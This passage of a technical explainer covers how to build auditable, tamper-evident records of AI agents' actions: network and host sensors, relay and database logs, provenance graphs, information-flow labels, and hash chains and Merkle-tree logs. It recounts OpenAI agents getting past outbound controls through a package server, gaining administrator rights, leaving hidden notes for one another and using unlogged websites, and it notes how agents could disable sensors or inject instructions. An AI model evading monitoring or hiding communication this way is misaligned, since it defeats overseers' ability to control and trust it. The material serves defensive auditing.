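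Gopalakrishna's system also holds each connection until a separate program approves it, which took a median of 4.3 milliseconds. The carrier lookup took 300 milliseconds, so the shop would hardly notice the added delay. However, the delay was measured on connections within one machine, and the largest test had only six containers and 600 connections.

A process tree can't trace data that passes through a file. If the delivery sub-agent saves a list of parcels and an unrelated nightly job uploads it, the tree doesn't link the upload to the agent. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks every file that the agent's processes write and every process that later reads one. It reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 test runs and slowed the test workloads by 0.2 to 3.5%. It doesn't yet record network connections, so the shop would need another sensor to record the upload.

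All these sensors rely on the agent being unable to gain administrator rights on the host. OpenAI's agents gained such rights in July 2026. An agent with those rights may be able to switch off the sensor, so the host should send each record to another machine immediately.

### Cluster and cloud logs

*Kubernetes*, widely used software for running containers across many machines, has a central server that handles requests to start containers, read stored passwords or change permissions. Its audit log can show who made each request and whether the server allowed it. Cloud providers keep a similar log, such as Amazon's CloudTrail, for their own management functions, which together form the *control plane*. Neither log contains the carrier lookup, because the data goes straight from the container to the carrier. The logs show two earlier steps, creating the sub-agent's container and reading the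 carrier's key.

A sensor on the host might record someone copying a credential, but it won't detect a stolen cloud credential being used on another machine. In an analysis of the July intrusion at Hugging Face, Elastic therefore recommends combining host sensors with Kubernetes audit logs and CloudTrail, and watching for credentials that are suddenly used from new addresses. Elastic sells software that does this, but OpenAI's experience supports the advice. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, unusual identity-related requests triggered the alert that led the company to its own agents on 19 July.

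Operators should check what these logs include by default. CloudTrail doesn't record reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns on that logging, and a self-managed Kubernetes cluster writes no audit log until an administrator supplies a policy.

### Recording denied attempts

A refused connection is worth recording even though no data moved. On the night of 9 July, an agent in an OpenAI cybersecurity test tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then found a route through an internal package server. A record of that second attempt could look like ordinary software installation. The refusal was a clearer warning, and it came two days before the agents extracted files from Hugging Face.

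Each layer has to record its own refusals, because a blocked attempt never reaches the layers after it. If the DNS server refuses to translate a name, the program may never try to connect, and if the kernel blocks the connection, nothing reaches the network. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to audit what an AI coding agent* (2026), OpenShell, the company's software for confining agents, records the destination, port, program and decision for every attempted outbound connection, including refused ones. It also keeps earlier versions of the rules, so an auditor can check which ones applied at the time.

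The record should include each attempt's outcome, or a blocked attempt will look like a successful one. Houssel and colleagues found that for most types of eBPF program, capturing the outcome roughly doubles the work per event. They avoided the extra work with a sensor that runs after all the kernel's other security checks. That sensor records only the operations those checks allowed, so an operator who also wants to record refusals needs a second sensor.

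### How much data this produces

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each opening 200 connections an hour, and each connection produces a 500-byte record:

1,000 × 200 × 500 bytes = 100,000,000 bytes, or 100 MB an hour

That comes to 2.4 GB a day, or about 880 GB a year before compression. If the DNS server, flow recorder, gateway and kernel sensor each write a record of that size, the total is four times as large. Even so, each log receives only about 56 records a second, so there is little reason to keep just a sample.

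Recording more than connections can raise the estimate. If every connection carried as much data as the carrier lookup, storing the content would add about 1.3 GB an hour. Kernel sensors can also produce many records for one action. In a test by Houssel and colleagues that started a small program 50,000 times, eAudit produced 4.1 million records, about 82 for each start. It makes sense to limit a permanent sensor to connections, program starts and selected files.

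Summaries of connections take up less space than individual records. *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring* (Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner, 2026) describes storing traffic between agents as matrices in a database, an approach tested with simulated agents. A table of how often each agent contacted each destination makes it quick to spot a new destination, but an investigator still needs the individual records to establish the order of events.

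### Relays

A *relay* is a service that makes requests on behalf of other programs. A *package mirror*, for example, stores copies of software packages and downloads any it lacks from a public registry. Hundreds of agents can then install software without their own internet access. A *web cache* does the same for web pages.

Suppose the shop also has a coding agent, which installs a package called `date-tools` through the mirror. The network log on the agent's side shows a connection to the mirror. The gateway's log shows a connection from the mirror to the registry. If thirty agents use the mirror in the same second, neither log shows which of them caused the download. The mirror handles both halves, so it has to record them together:

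```
time       14:20:03.518
caller     /agents/coding, run r-81c0
request    package date-tools 4.1
cache      no stored copy
fetched    registry.example, 48,200 bytes
result     success
```

If the registry redirects the mirror to another server, the record should include that server too. If the mirror already has a copy of what the agent requested, it makes no outside connection, so its log may be the only record of what the agent received.

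The caller field can identify an individual agent only if that agent has its own credential. OpenAI gave many of its research containers the same credential for Artifactory, the package server that its agents misused, so the account name alone couldn't show which agent had connected.

OpenAI had used relays partly to reduce its agents' direct contact with the internet. Artifactory supplied packages, and a service called WebCache supplied web content to some workloads. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages, and agents made it send arbitrary internet requests for them. A log of the containers' own connections would show this traffic as going to an approved internal server.

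The agents also gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Once an agent can control a relay, the relay's own log is no longer independent evidence. The operator therefore needs a second record, from a gateway between the relay and the internet that the agents cannot control. A package mirror normally contacts only a few registries, so a connection to any other site should stand out in the gateway's record. An outbound connection with no matching request in the mirror's log also needs an explanation.

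Relays can also carry messages between agents. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on Artifactory, first in files and later in folder names. Each agent connected only to the server, so a flow log would contain no connection between two agents. The relay's log can reveal the exchange only if it includes uploads and new folders as well as downloads.

Once traffic leaves a company's network, it may pass through relays that belong to others. For example, OpenAI's agents sent requests through an application that a customer hosted with Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI's network logs could at best show the connection to Modal. Any record of where the application connected next would belong to Modal or its customer.

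### The monitoring OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) said that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and was improving how it collects and monitors security logs. The technical report of 26 August gave more detail.

| Area | Announced change |
|---|---|
| Network | Gateways and independent firewalls; alerts on attempted as well as successful circumvention; checks of approved connections for intrusion, data theft and unusual volume |
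| Host | More sensors to detect unusual workloads and programs that gain extra privileges |
| Control plane | A common minimum of monitoring for identity, network and control-plane activity across research environments |
| Testing | Tripwires, and automated probes that regularly test the controls |

OpenAI also said that high-risk workloads may no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached-access service for specific tasks. This restriction addresses the relay problem, but the cached service is itself a relay. In announcing its monitoring changes, OpenAI didn't specify whether that service will log each outbound fetch with the caller's identity. OpenAI said several of the changes were still in progress.

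Outsiders kept finding activity after the report. On 10 September, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) described more than ten previously undisclosed websites that the agents had used for unauthorised communication, based on six independent investigations and data that Reuters reviewed. A company may leave a site out of its account because it never logged the visits, didn't find them in its logs, or chose not to name the site.

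## Recording database queries and where the data went

A network log can show that the refund agent's runtime exchanged a few kilobytes with the orders database at 14:02, but not whose order the agent read. The database's own log can supply much of that detail, but it can't show what the agent did with the data afterward. To find out whether a customer's address left the shop, an auditor also has to connect the query to the agent's later emails and requests.

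### What a database can log

Most databases can record logins, the text of each statement, the tables it touched and the number of rows it returned, but they rarely record the rows themselves. PostgreSQL, an open-source database, has basic statement logging built in, and a free extension called pgAudit adds details that auditors need. The pgAudit documentation gives the example of a script that assembles a table's name from two fragments. Searching the ordinary log for the full name finds nothing, but pgAudit also logs the statement that the script produced, which contains the full name. It can also log the queries inside a stored function that the refund agent calls.

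The extension logs nothing until an administrator chooses which classes of statement to record, such as reads, writes or permission changes. Table names in read and write entries, parameter values and row counts each need a further setting. With all of these on, the refund agent's query could produce this entry:

```
2026-09-14 14:02:07 UTC tmp-5521 shop [20417]: AUDIT: SESSION,1,1,READ,SELECT,
TABLE,public.orders,"select address, price, tracking_no from orders
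where order_no = $1",4417,1
```

The line begins with the time, login, database and process number, followed by a read of the `orders` table and the statement itself. The `$1` in the statement is a placeholder for the order number, 4417, which comes next, and the final 1 is the number of rows. Without the parameter setting, the log would contain `<not logged>` in place of 4417 and wouldn't show which order the agent read.

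An administrator can attach audit settings to a PostgreSQL role, but logins that belong to the role don't inherit them. If the credential store creates a short-lived login, `tmp-5521`, as a member of `refund_agent`, the settings on `refund_agent` don't apply to it. Only a superuser, PostgreSQL's most powerful kind of account, can change these settings, so the credential store would need superuser access to apply them to each new login. It makes sense to turn logging on for the whole database instead.

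The agent itself must not have a superuser account either, because pgAudit can't reliably audit one. The statement numbers also increase when pgAudit skips a statement, so a gap doesn't prove that someone deleted an entry. On a managed service, the records may be in two places. According to Google Cloud's *About pgAudit*, the company's PostgreSQL service creates audit records asynchronously and puts administrative operations in a separate log.

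A log of every statement can grow larger than the data. To save space, the shop could log only queries that involve the address column, but it would have to add each new table to the logging rules by hand. The shop has little need to save space if its agent sends only a few queries per refund.

### Which rows the agent read

Order 4417 is an easy case because the query names it. Suppose the agent asks for twenty orders that are more than a week late. The log records the condition and the number 20, but not which orders the query returned. If an investigator runs the query again a month later, she gets different orders, because the late parcels have since arrived. She could use a backup to restore the database to its state at 14:02 and run the query there, but it may still return a different twenty if the query didn't specify how to sort the results.

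A *row-level policy* can narrow down which rows a query could have returned. It is a condition that PostgreSQL adds to every query on a table, for example that a run can see only the orders of the customer it is acting for. In a run for customer 2093, even a query for all orders would then return only that customer's. An auditor who has the policy and the log of changes to it can rule out other customers' orders without seeing the result. Superusers bypass these policies, and so does the table's owner by default. The database also needs the number of the customer the run is for. If that number comes from a connection setting and the agent writes its own SQL, the agent may be able to change the setting, so a gateway should supply the number and reject statements that alter it.

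Giving each kind of agent its own database role further narrows down which data an agent could have accessed. If the refund agent's role has no permission to read the staff table, the auditor can rule out that table even when log entries are missing. She needs a history of the role's permissions to be sure.

The most direct solution is for the gateway to record a *result fingerprint*, which consists of the order number and a hash of the contents of each row that passes through. The number takes 8 bytes and the hash 32, so a result with 900 orders takes 36 KB. The order numbers identify the customers, and the hashes let an investigator check whether a row from a backup matches what the agent received. As with hashed arguments, each hash should use a secret key. A single hash of the whole result would take less space, but it wouldn't identify the customers.

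### Pooled connections

Opening a database connection takes time and memory, so many programs share a *connection pool*. The pool might keep ten connections open and assign one to each run that needs it. All ten logged in as `shop_app` when the pool started, so the database log has that name beside every query. Giving each run its own credential doesn't help identify which run sent a query if the credential isn't passed from the pool to the database.

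The pool can switch to the agent's role before each query with `SET ROLE`. This changes the permissions, but the login name at the start of the log line is still `shop_app`. To identify the agent, the auditor has to find the preceding `SET ROLE` entry with the same process number, which exists only if the shop logs that class of command.

Another method puts the run number in the query as a comment:

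```
select address, price from orders where order_no = $1 /* run=r-7f3a trace=5c1e */
```

When a query includes the run number in a comment, the database ignores the comment, but the audit log keeps it with the statement, whichever connection the pool used. Any program that writes SQL can also write a false comment, so the gateway should check the agent's token, remove any existing comments, and then add the run number itself.

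Some connection pools store the run number as a setting on the borrowed connection. If the connection passes to another run before the pool clears the setting, the second run's queries appear under the first run's number. A wrong number is worse than no number, because an investigator would have no reason to doubt it. PostgreSQL can limit a setting to one transaction, which prevents the number from carrying over.

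### Document search

The refund agent also looks up the shop's returns policy in a *vector store*. This kind of database stores documents as passages, each with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent the passage's meaning. The search software converts the agent's question into numbers in the same way, and the store returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

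A log of the search as the store receives it might contain a thousand numbers that no person can read. Repeating the search later may give other passages, because the shop has edited a document or changed the embedding model. The record should therefore identify the passages themselves:

```
time        14:03:22
run         r-7f3a, for customer-2093
question    parcel lost, refund or replacement?
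index       help-docs, built 13 September 2026
returned    returns-policy v7, passage 4
            returns-policy v7, passage 2
            carrier-guide v3, passage 9
sent on     returns-policy v7, passages 4 and 2
```

The last line is there because a runtime often fetches more passages than it gives the model. A hash of each passage would let the auditor confirm its wording later. If the search software removes passages that the customer isn't allowed to see, the record should list those too, as with refused connections.

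Commercial products often record which files an AI system accessed, but not which passages. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, can search a company's documents and emails to answer an employee's question. Microsoft describes an audit record that lists each file or message Copilot accessed, with its sensitivity label, the action taken, whether the action succeeded, and any policy that blocked it. The common fields it describes don't include the passages. If Copilot used a 200-page personnel file, an auditor could see that it read the file, but not which employee's page it read.

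### The Copilot audit-log gap

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing software that relies on Copilot's audit records. He noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file that the audit log did not name. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the gap depended on how the user phrased the request, so a dishonest employee could cause it deliberately, but it could also happen by accident. heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already described the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

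Microsoft's response is known mainly from Korman's account. The company classed the flaw as "important", one level below "critical", and told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, and said on a call that it had no plans to inform customers. A few days after the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) described a test in which the audit record for a similar request listed the files. The result supports Microsoft's claim that the gap is closed, but it was only one test. The fix can't restore entries that Copilot failed to write before August 2025, so a company investigating an older leak can't treat a missing entry as proof that Copilot didn't use the file.

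Other Copilot logs have had problems since then. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found four kinds of administrative change in Microsoft's tool for building agents that left no record. They included removing an agent's login requirement and turning off logging of its conversations. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in November Datadog found that two were again missing from the log. In March 2026 the log still recorded those two only intermittently, and Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

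An operator building its own search tool can avoid a gap like Korman's by having the search software write the log entry before it passes any text to the model. The entry will then exist regardless of how the user words the request or what the model answers.

### Provenance graphs

Query and search logs record what went into the agent. To follow the data further, an auditor can use a *provenance graph*, which links each piece of data to the step that produced it and the data that step used. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes PROV, a general model for such graphs. Its nodes are *entities* (pieces of data), *activities* (steps that used or produced data), and *agents* (whoever was responsible). In PROV, "agent" covers people as well as software, so the customer is an agent too.

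*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends this model with the parts specific to AI agents, such as prompts and model calls, and connects them to the larger workflow. It argues that earlier extensions for software agents came too early to include these concepts. Suppose the refund agent finishes by emailing the customer. Its graph could contain these steps:

| Step | Data used | Data produced | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
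| Database query | Row for order 4417 | Result with address, price and tracking number | Refund agent, for customer 2093 |
| Carrier lookup | Tracking number | Reply "lost" | Delivery sub-agent, for the refund agent |
| Refund | Order number, price, carrier's reply | Payment receipt | Refund agent, for customer 2093 |
| Model call | Customer's message, database result, carrier's reply, receipt | Draft email | Refund agent, for customer 2093 |
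| Send email | Draft email | Sent email | Refund agent, for customer 2093 |

An auditor can follow the graph backwards from the sent email to the draft, the model call, the database result and the row. If the customer's address turns up somewhere it shouldn't be, she can start at the row and go forwards to everything that might have received it. The carrier request used only the tracking number, so she can rule it out if the record of its contents is accurate. The model's input included the address, so she has to read the email to find out whether the output did too.

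Surapani and colleagues keep the provenance graph separate from the delegation graph, which records who delegated authority to whom. The carrier appears in both because the agent needs permission to contact it and also receives text from it. If the carrier's reply contained hidden instructions to refund a second order, the delegation graph might show that the agent had permission to make refunds, and the provenance graph would show that the request for the second refund came from the carrier rather than the customer.

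PROV's relations need some additions to describe how an agent uses evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, keeps PROV's relations for using, producing and deriving data, and gives stricter meanings to others, such as one step triggering another. It also adds "support" and "contradict", which PROV can't express directly. If the email tells the customer that her parcel is lost, the carrier's reply supports that statement. A program can automatically record that the model received the reply, but somebody has to compare the two texts to decide whether the reply supports the email.

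### Labels that travel with the data

Reading a graph takes time, and an operator may want to stop an email before the agent sends it. *Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and updates them at each step. A label can record who may receive the data and whether its source is trusted. When a program combines several pieces of data, the result inherits the strictest restrictions of its inputs and is only as trustworthy as the least trusted input.

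CaMeL, one of the systems that Chen and colleagues review, keeps trusted instructions apart from untrusted data and restricts how tools may use each. Their sample audit record borrows its labels from CaMeL. With field names based on theirs, the entry for the model call that writes the refund email might contain:

```
input_labels       customer-message: customer-2093, trusted
                   order-4417: customer-2093, trusted
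                   carrier-reply: customer-2093, untrusted
output_labels      email-draft: customer-2093, untrusted
taint_propagation  model call -> send_email
```

The draft may go to customer 2093, but the text is untrusted because the carrier's reply could have influenced it. If the agent saves a note for later runs, the label should go with it. Chen and colleagues' sample memory entry records the label, the tool call that supplied the content and the policy that allowed the agent to save it. Few researchers have tested records like this. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks, and none checks whether actions and saved notes have a verifiable source.

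An agent's decisions can also reveal data. If the agent contacts an outside repair firm only when a customer's private notes mention a disability, the firm could learn something about the customer from receiving the message, even if the message contains nothing from the notes. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep data between requests, therefore gives every action inside a branch or loop the labels of the data that decided whether that action would run. It also uses a model without tools to read untrusted text, and that model's output keeps the labels of everything the model read.

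*APPA* (2026) assigns a label to the whole run. If *L* is the set of parties who may receive the run's output and *D* is the set who may receive the data it has just read, the rule amounts to keeping only the parties in both sets:

*L*′ = *L* ∩ *D*

Suppose the refund agent starts with *L* = {customer, carrier, staff}. Reading the order, which all three may see, leaves *L* unchanged. Reading an internal fraud note that only staff may see (*D* = {staff}) reduces *L* to {staff}. The agent may then no longer email the customer, and no later read can add her back. *APPA* therefore works out the new label before making a call. If the call would narrow the label, it goes ahead only if someone has accepted the restriction. An auditor can use the record of that acceptance to see why the agent could no longer answer the customer.

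### When labels spread to everything

Labels work well for ordinary programs because an engineer can examine which inputs affect each output. But in a language model, any part of the input may influence any word of the reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem. For now, the safe assumption is that each output carries the labels of every input, so the labels soon apply to everything and no longer distinguish one piece of data from another.

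Suppose the refund agent handles forty lost parcels in one long run. It reads one order, emails that customer and moves on, but everything it has read stays in the model's input. Its first email gets one customer's label, the second gets two and the fortieth gets forty:

1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 labels

If each email used only one order, 40 of those labels are correct and 780 are false. A rule that lets the agent send each customer's data only to that customer would block every email after the first. An auditor checking whether the first customer's address leaked would have to examine all 40 emails.

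Forty separate runs would produce just forty labels, all correct, so the system's design matters a lot. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, varied the structure of agent systems and measured how much useful work the labels prevented. Some structural features predicted the loss closely, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The size of the system and how it divided tools among agents both had a substantial effect, but they conclude that better design can't remove the problem entirely. For example, a single complaint might require the agent to read an order, a fraud note and a contract, each with different restrictions.

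The runtime can keep some data out of the model's input, for example by giving the model the placeholder `ADDRESS_1` and inserting the real address only when it sends the email. A system called FIDES works similarly, giving each variable its own label and providing commands to hide or reveal its value. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) argues that FIDES depends on the model to enforce its rules, so an attacker who confuses the model can get around them, but Chen and colleagues cite FIDES as an example of fixed policy checks outside the model. Hiding a value works only if the model doesn't need to read it, so it would work for the street name on a parcel but not for a complaint the model has to summarise.

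*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a second model to compare each outgoing message with the protected records. This model receives only the records and the message. It can recognise reworded private information, which a search for exact text would miss. It can still make mistakes, so an auditor learns less from its verdict than from a copy of the message.

*AgentLoupe* (2026) limits how far labels spread through the machine. Its kernel sensor passes a label from a process to the programs it starts, the files it writes and the connections it opens. Each independent prompt gets a new label, although a file written earlier can still pass its label on. This keeps the labels specific, as long as the prompts are independent.

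Researchers are also trying to estimate which inputs influenced an output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives each label a source, a time and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Sightline* (2026) removes labels from inputs that don't appear to have contributed to a tool call. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. If it did equally well on the forty refunds, 390 false labels would remain beside the 40 correct ones. This would shorten the auditor's search but sometimes hide a real connection. The operator should therefore keep the full set of labels and use the estimate to decide which emails to examine first.

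Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need *declassification*, a controlled way to remove labels. In the shop, a short program could read the carrier's reply and return only "lost", "delivered" or "in transit". The carrier could still lie about the parcel, but it could no longer pass hidden instructions to the refund agent, so the shop could reasonably remove the "untrusted" label for that purpose. The trail should record each removal and the version of the program that made it, so that an auditor can check what the program could let through.

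## Making alterations to the record detectable

Administrators can often edit query logs, gateway records and transcripts as part of their work. An operator can still arrange the records so that any later change produces a mismatch that an auditor can find.

### A hash chain over three records

A hash chain computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*)

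*H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value, often all zeros. Suppose the refund agent's trail contains three records. A month later, an employee changes the carrier's reply in the second record from "lost" to "delivered", so that the refund looks unjustified. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Content | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
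|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, read order 4417 | `3fa1` | `3fa1` |
| 2 | 14:04, carrier's reply: ~~lost~~ delivered | `9b1f` | `e952` |
| 3 | 14:06, refund €60 | `41d8` | `0c6f` |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at record 2. If the employee also replaces that record's stored hash with `e952`, the mismatch moves to record 3, whose stored hash depends on `9b1f`. To hide the change, the employee has to replace every hash from record 2 onwards.

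SHA-256 is public and needs no secret, so a short program can recompute a chain of a million records in seconds. The employee can also delete record 3, because the first two records form a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' work in synthetic biology, acknowledges both weaknesses in its own log. Its chain detects accidental damage and changes by people without special access, but the same administrators control the log and the program that checks it, so they could rewrite the log unnoticed.

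### Signing keys

A secret key makes the chain harder to recompute. A *message authentication code* (MAC) works like a hash, except that computing it requires the key, so someone without the key can change a record but can't compute a valid code for the new version. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a design for safety limits that persist while an agent runs in a loop, builds its chain from MACs and includes each record's position in the calculation.

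Anyone who checks a MAC needs the key that created it, and could use that key to forge records. With a digital signature, the auditor needs only the public key, which can't produce signatures.

In either case, the secret key must be outside the agent's trust boundary. The shop could have the gateway do the signing, on a machine where the agent can't run commands. It could also keep the key in a separate device that produces signatures but never releases the key. An intruder who took over the gateway couldn't steal the key from this device, but might be able to make the device sign altered copies of old records.

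### Keys that change after every record

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to protect old records even from an intruder who takes over the logging machine and finds its current key. Applied to the shop's gateway, their method works as follows:

1. Before the log starts, the gateway and a trusted machine share a secret key, *K*₁.
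2. The gateway writes record 1, extends the hash chain, and uses *K*₁ to compute a MAC of the new hash.
3. It hashes *K*₁ to get *K*₂, then erases *K*₁.
4. It uses *K*₂ for record 2, hashes it to get *K*₃, and so on.

Suppose an intruder takes over the gateway after record 3. The gateway then holds only *K*₄. A hash can't be run backwards, so the intruder can't recover *K*₂ or compute a valid MAC for an altered record 2. The trusted machine still has *K*₁, so it can compute all the later keys and check the whole log.

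The intruder can delete records but can't write valid replacements, so the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. The method also notifies the trusted machine when a log starts and adds a closing record when the log ends, so the trusted machine can detect a missing file or a missing end. A small weakness remains, since an intruder who arrives between steps 2 and 3 finds the key for the record just written.

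Schneier and Kelsey note that once intruders control the machine, they can write any new records they like. Cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes write-once storage or a paper printout. Schneier and Kelsey mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose in the 1980s.

They also point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection can send each record to the trusted machine as it writes it. The shop's gateway probably has such a connection, so copying records immediately would give it most of the protection it needs. Keys that change are more useful for a coding agent on a laptop that spends hours offline.

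Cryptographers call this property *forward security*. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) formally defines it, presents constructions with proofs, and applies them to logs that have to survive a break-in.

An auditor who has *K*₁ can forge the entire log, so the shop can't safely give that key to outsiders. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter note that shared-key logs are therefore unsuitable for public audits, and that public-key alternatives require a lot of computation from both the logger and the auditor. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) lets an auditor check a log without having the secret used to write it.

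### Giving the latest hash to someone else

Keys don't protect a log from an operator who controls all of them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that a log within the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. The operator can reduce the need for that trust by regularly sending the log's latest hash to another organisation.

If the shop sends `41d8` to an outside auditor at 14:07, it can't later change any of the three records without getting a different third hash. The auditor learns nothing about the customer from the hash. The shop should also send the number of records, so the auditor can find the right place in a longer log.

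The latest published hash doesn't protect records written after it. If the shop publishes a hash every minute, an intruder could still rewrite up to a minute of records. *Safety Does Not Compose* stores a checkpoint with the log's length after each round of the agent's loop, so at most one round is exposed.

Two machines can also protect each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey extend their method by having each machine write the other's latest hash into its own log. If the shop's gateway and the carrier's server did this every hour, the shop would need the carrier's help to rewrite last week's records without detection.

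### Proving one record among a million

Suppose the shop and the carrier disagree about what the carrier replied at 14:04, and the carrier has the shop's latest published hash. With a simple hash chain, the shop would have to hand over every record since 14:04 to show that its version leads to that hash. Those records could describe a million accesses to other customers' data.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Here is a tree for the three refund records and a fourth for the email that the agent then sent to the customer:

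```
                root = H(p, q)
              /                \
       p = H(a, b)          q = H(c, d)
        /       \            /       \
       a         b          c         d
    record 1  record 2   record 3  record 4
```

The letters *a* to *d* are the hashes of the four records. The shop publishes only the root. It uses an *inclusion proof* to show that record 2 is in the tree, giving the carrier record 2 and two hashes, *a* and *q*. The carrier hashes record 2 to get *b*, combines *a* and *b* to get *p*, and combines *p* and *q* to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the shop hasn't changed record 2 since publication.

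Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For 1,048,576 records, the tree has 20 levels above the records' own hashes:

1,048,576 = 2²⁰, so the proof needs 20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

A log twice as long would need a 672-byte proof. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes keeping agents' actions in such a log, cites 2009 work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a 3 KB proof. The proof for record 2 includes a hash of record 1, so if record 1 is short, the carrier could guess its contents and check the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the shop should add a random value to each record before hashing it.

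The tree also allows a *consistency proof*, which shows that the shop has only added records since an earlier root. Suppose the log grows from four records to eight. The new root combines the old root with the root of records 5 to 8. The shop gives the auditor the root of records 5 to 8, and she combines it with the old root she already has. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are unchanged and in the same order. The proof needs a few more hashes when the old log's length isn't a power of two, but never more than 21 in total for a log of a million records.

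### Witnesses and split views

The shop could keep two trees and show one to its auditor and the other to the carrier. Each tree would pass every inclusion and consistency check, so the auditor and the carrier would discover the deception only if they compared roots. Cryptographers call this a *split view*.

Certificate Transparency faced the same problem. It uses public Merkle-tree logs to record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. If somebody obtains a false certificate for a bank's website, the bank can find it there. The log's operator signs each new root, so two conflicting signed roots would prove misconduct. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' runs, the original design called for browsers and other clients to exchange the roots they had seen but left the method for later work.

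*NovaFabric* instead uses *witnesses*, an approach it credits to Syta and colleagues. Witnesses, which are servers run by independent organisations, sign each new root before anyone else accepts it. A witness never needs access to the records. It can store the last root it signed and refuse to sign the next one without a consistency proof.

Suppose the shop has five witnesses, and the auditor and the carrier each accept a root only if at least three witnesses have signed it. To show the auditor one log and the carrier another, the shop would need three signatures on each of two conflicting roots. That makes six signatures from five witnesses, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse, so the shop would need a dishonest one, whose signatures on both roots would be evidence. If the auditor and the carrier required four signatures, at least three witnesses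 would have to sign both roots, but an outage at any two witnesses would stop the shop from publishing new roots.

Witnesses check only that the log grows consistently, so they would sign a root that covers false records. They also can't detect when the shop fails to add a record. With Certificate Transparency, major browsers discourage such omissions by rejecting new certificates that lack evidence of logging. An orders database, however, normally answers a query whether or not anyone has logged it. The shop could configure its own database to reject any query that doesn't come through the recording gateway, but it can't impose that rule on the carrier.

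The carrier could instead provide a record of its own. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner, and publish it in a log with witnesses. The owner can then find all receipts for a given access token. Because the service writes the receipts, neither the agent nor the company running it can leave one out. However, the carrier and the payment service would both have to adopt the protocol, since a service that hasn't adopted it would produce no receipts.

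### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these methods in one system and measures the overhead. The recorder writes a structured record of each action, including the tool call the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also records which documents the agent used, which version of its code was running, and which other agent delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some model providers may forbid customers from storing it.

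The recorder stores the content separately from the record that goes into the hash chain, and can encrypt it. The record contains a hash of the content and a few plain fields, such as the tool's name and the time. After every 100 records, the recorder builds a Merkle tree and combines its root *M*ₜ with the result for the previous batch:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

It then writes *R*ₜ to a *blockchain*, a public ledger that many computers copy and that no single organisation can rewrite. The ledger receives only the 32-byte hash and a link to the previous hash. If someone later deletes a whole batch, the next batch's hash no longer fits the sequence.

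In a dispute, the shop can give an auditor the decryption keys for three records without revealing the other 97 in the batch. But if a court orders the shop to hand over the key for the whole batch, the recipient can read every record.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated actions at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows at how many positions each version of the system detected the change.

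| Change | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder records | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Present a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last record, which has no later hash to expose them. These results depend on the later hashes being unchanged. An intruder who recomputed them would have passed the chain-only check at all ten positions, so the figure of 9 out of 10 is a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker. In the last row, the checker needed the original log's published hashes because the second version was valid by itself.

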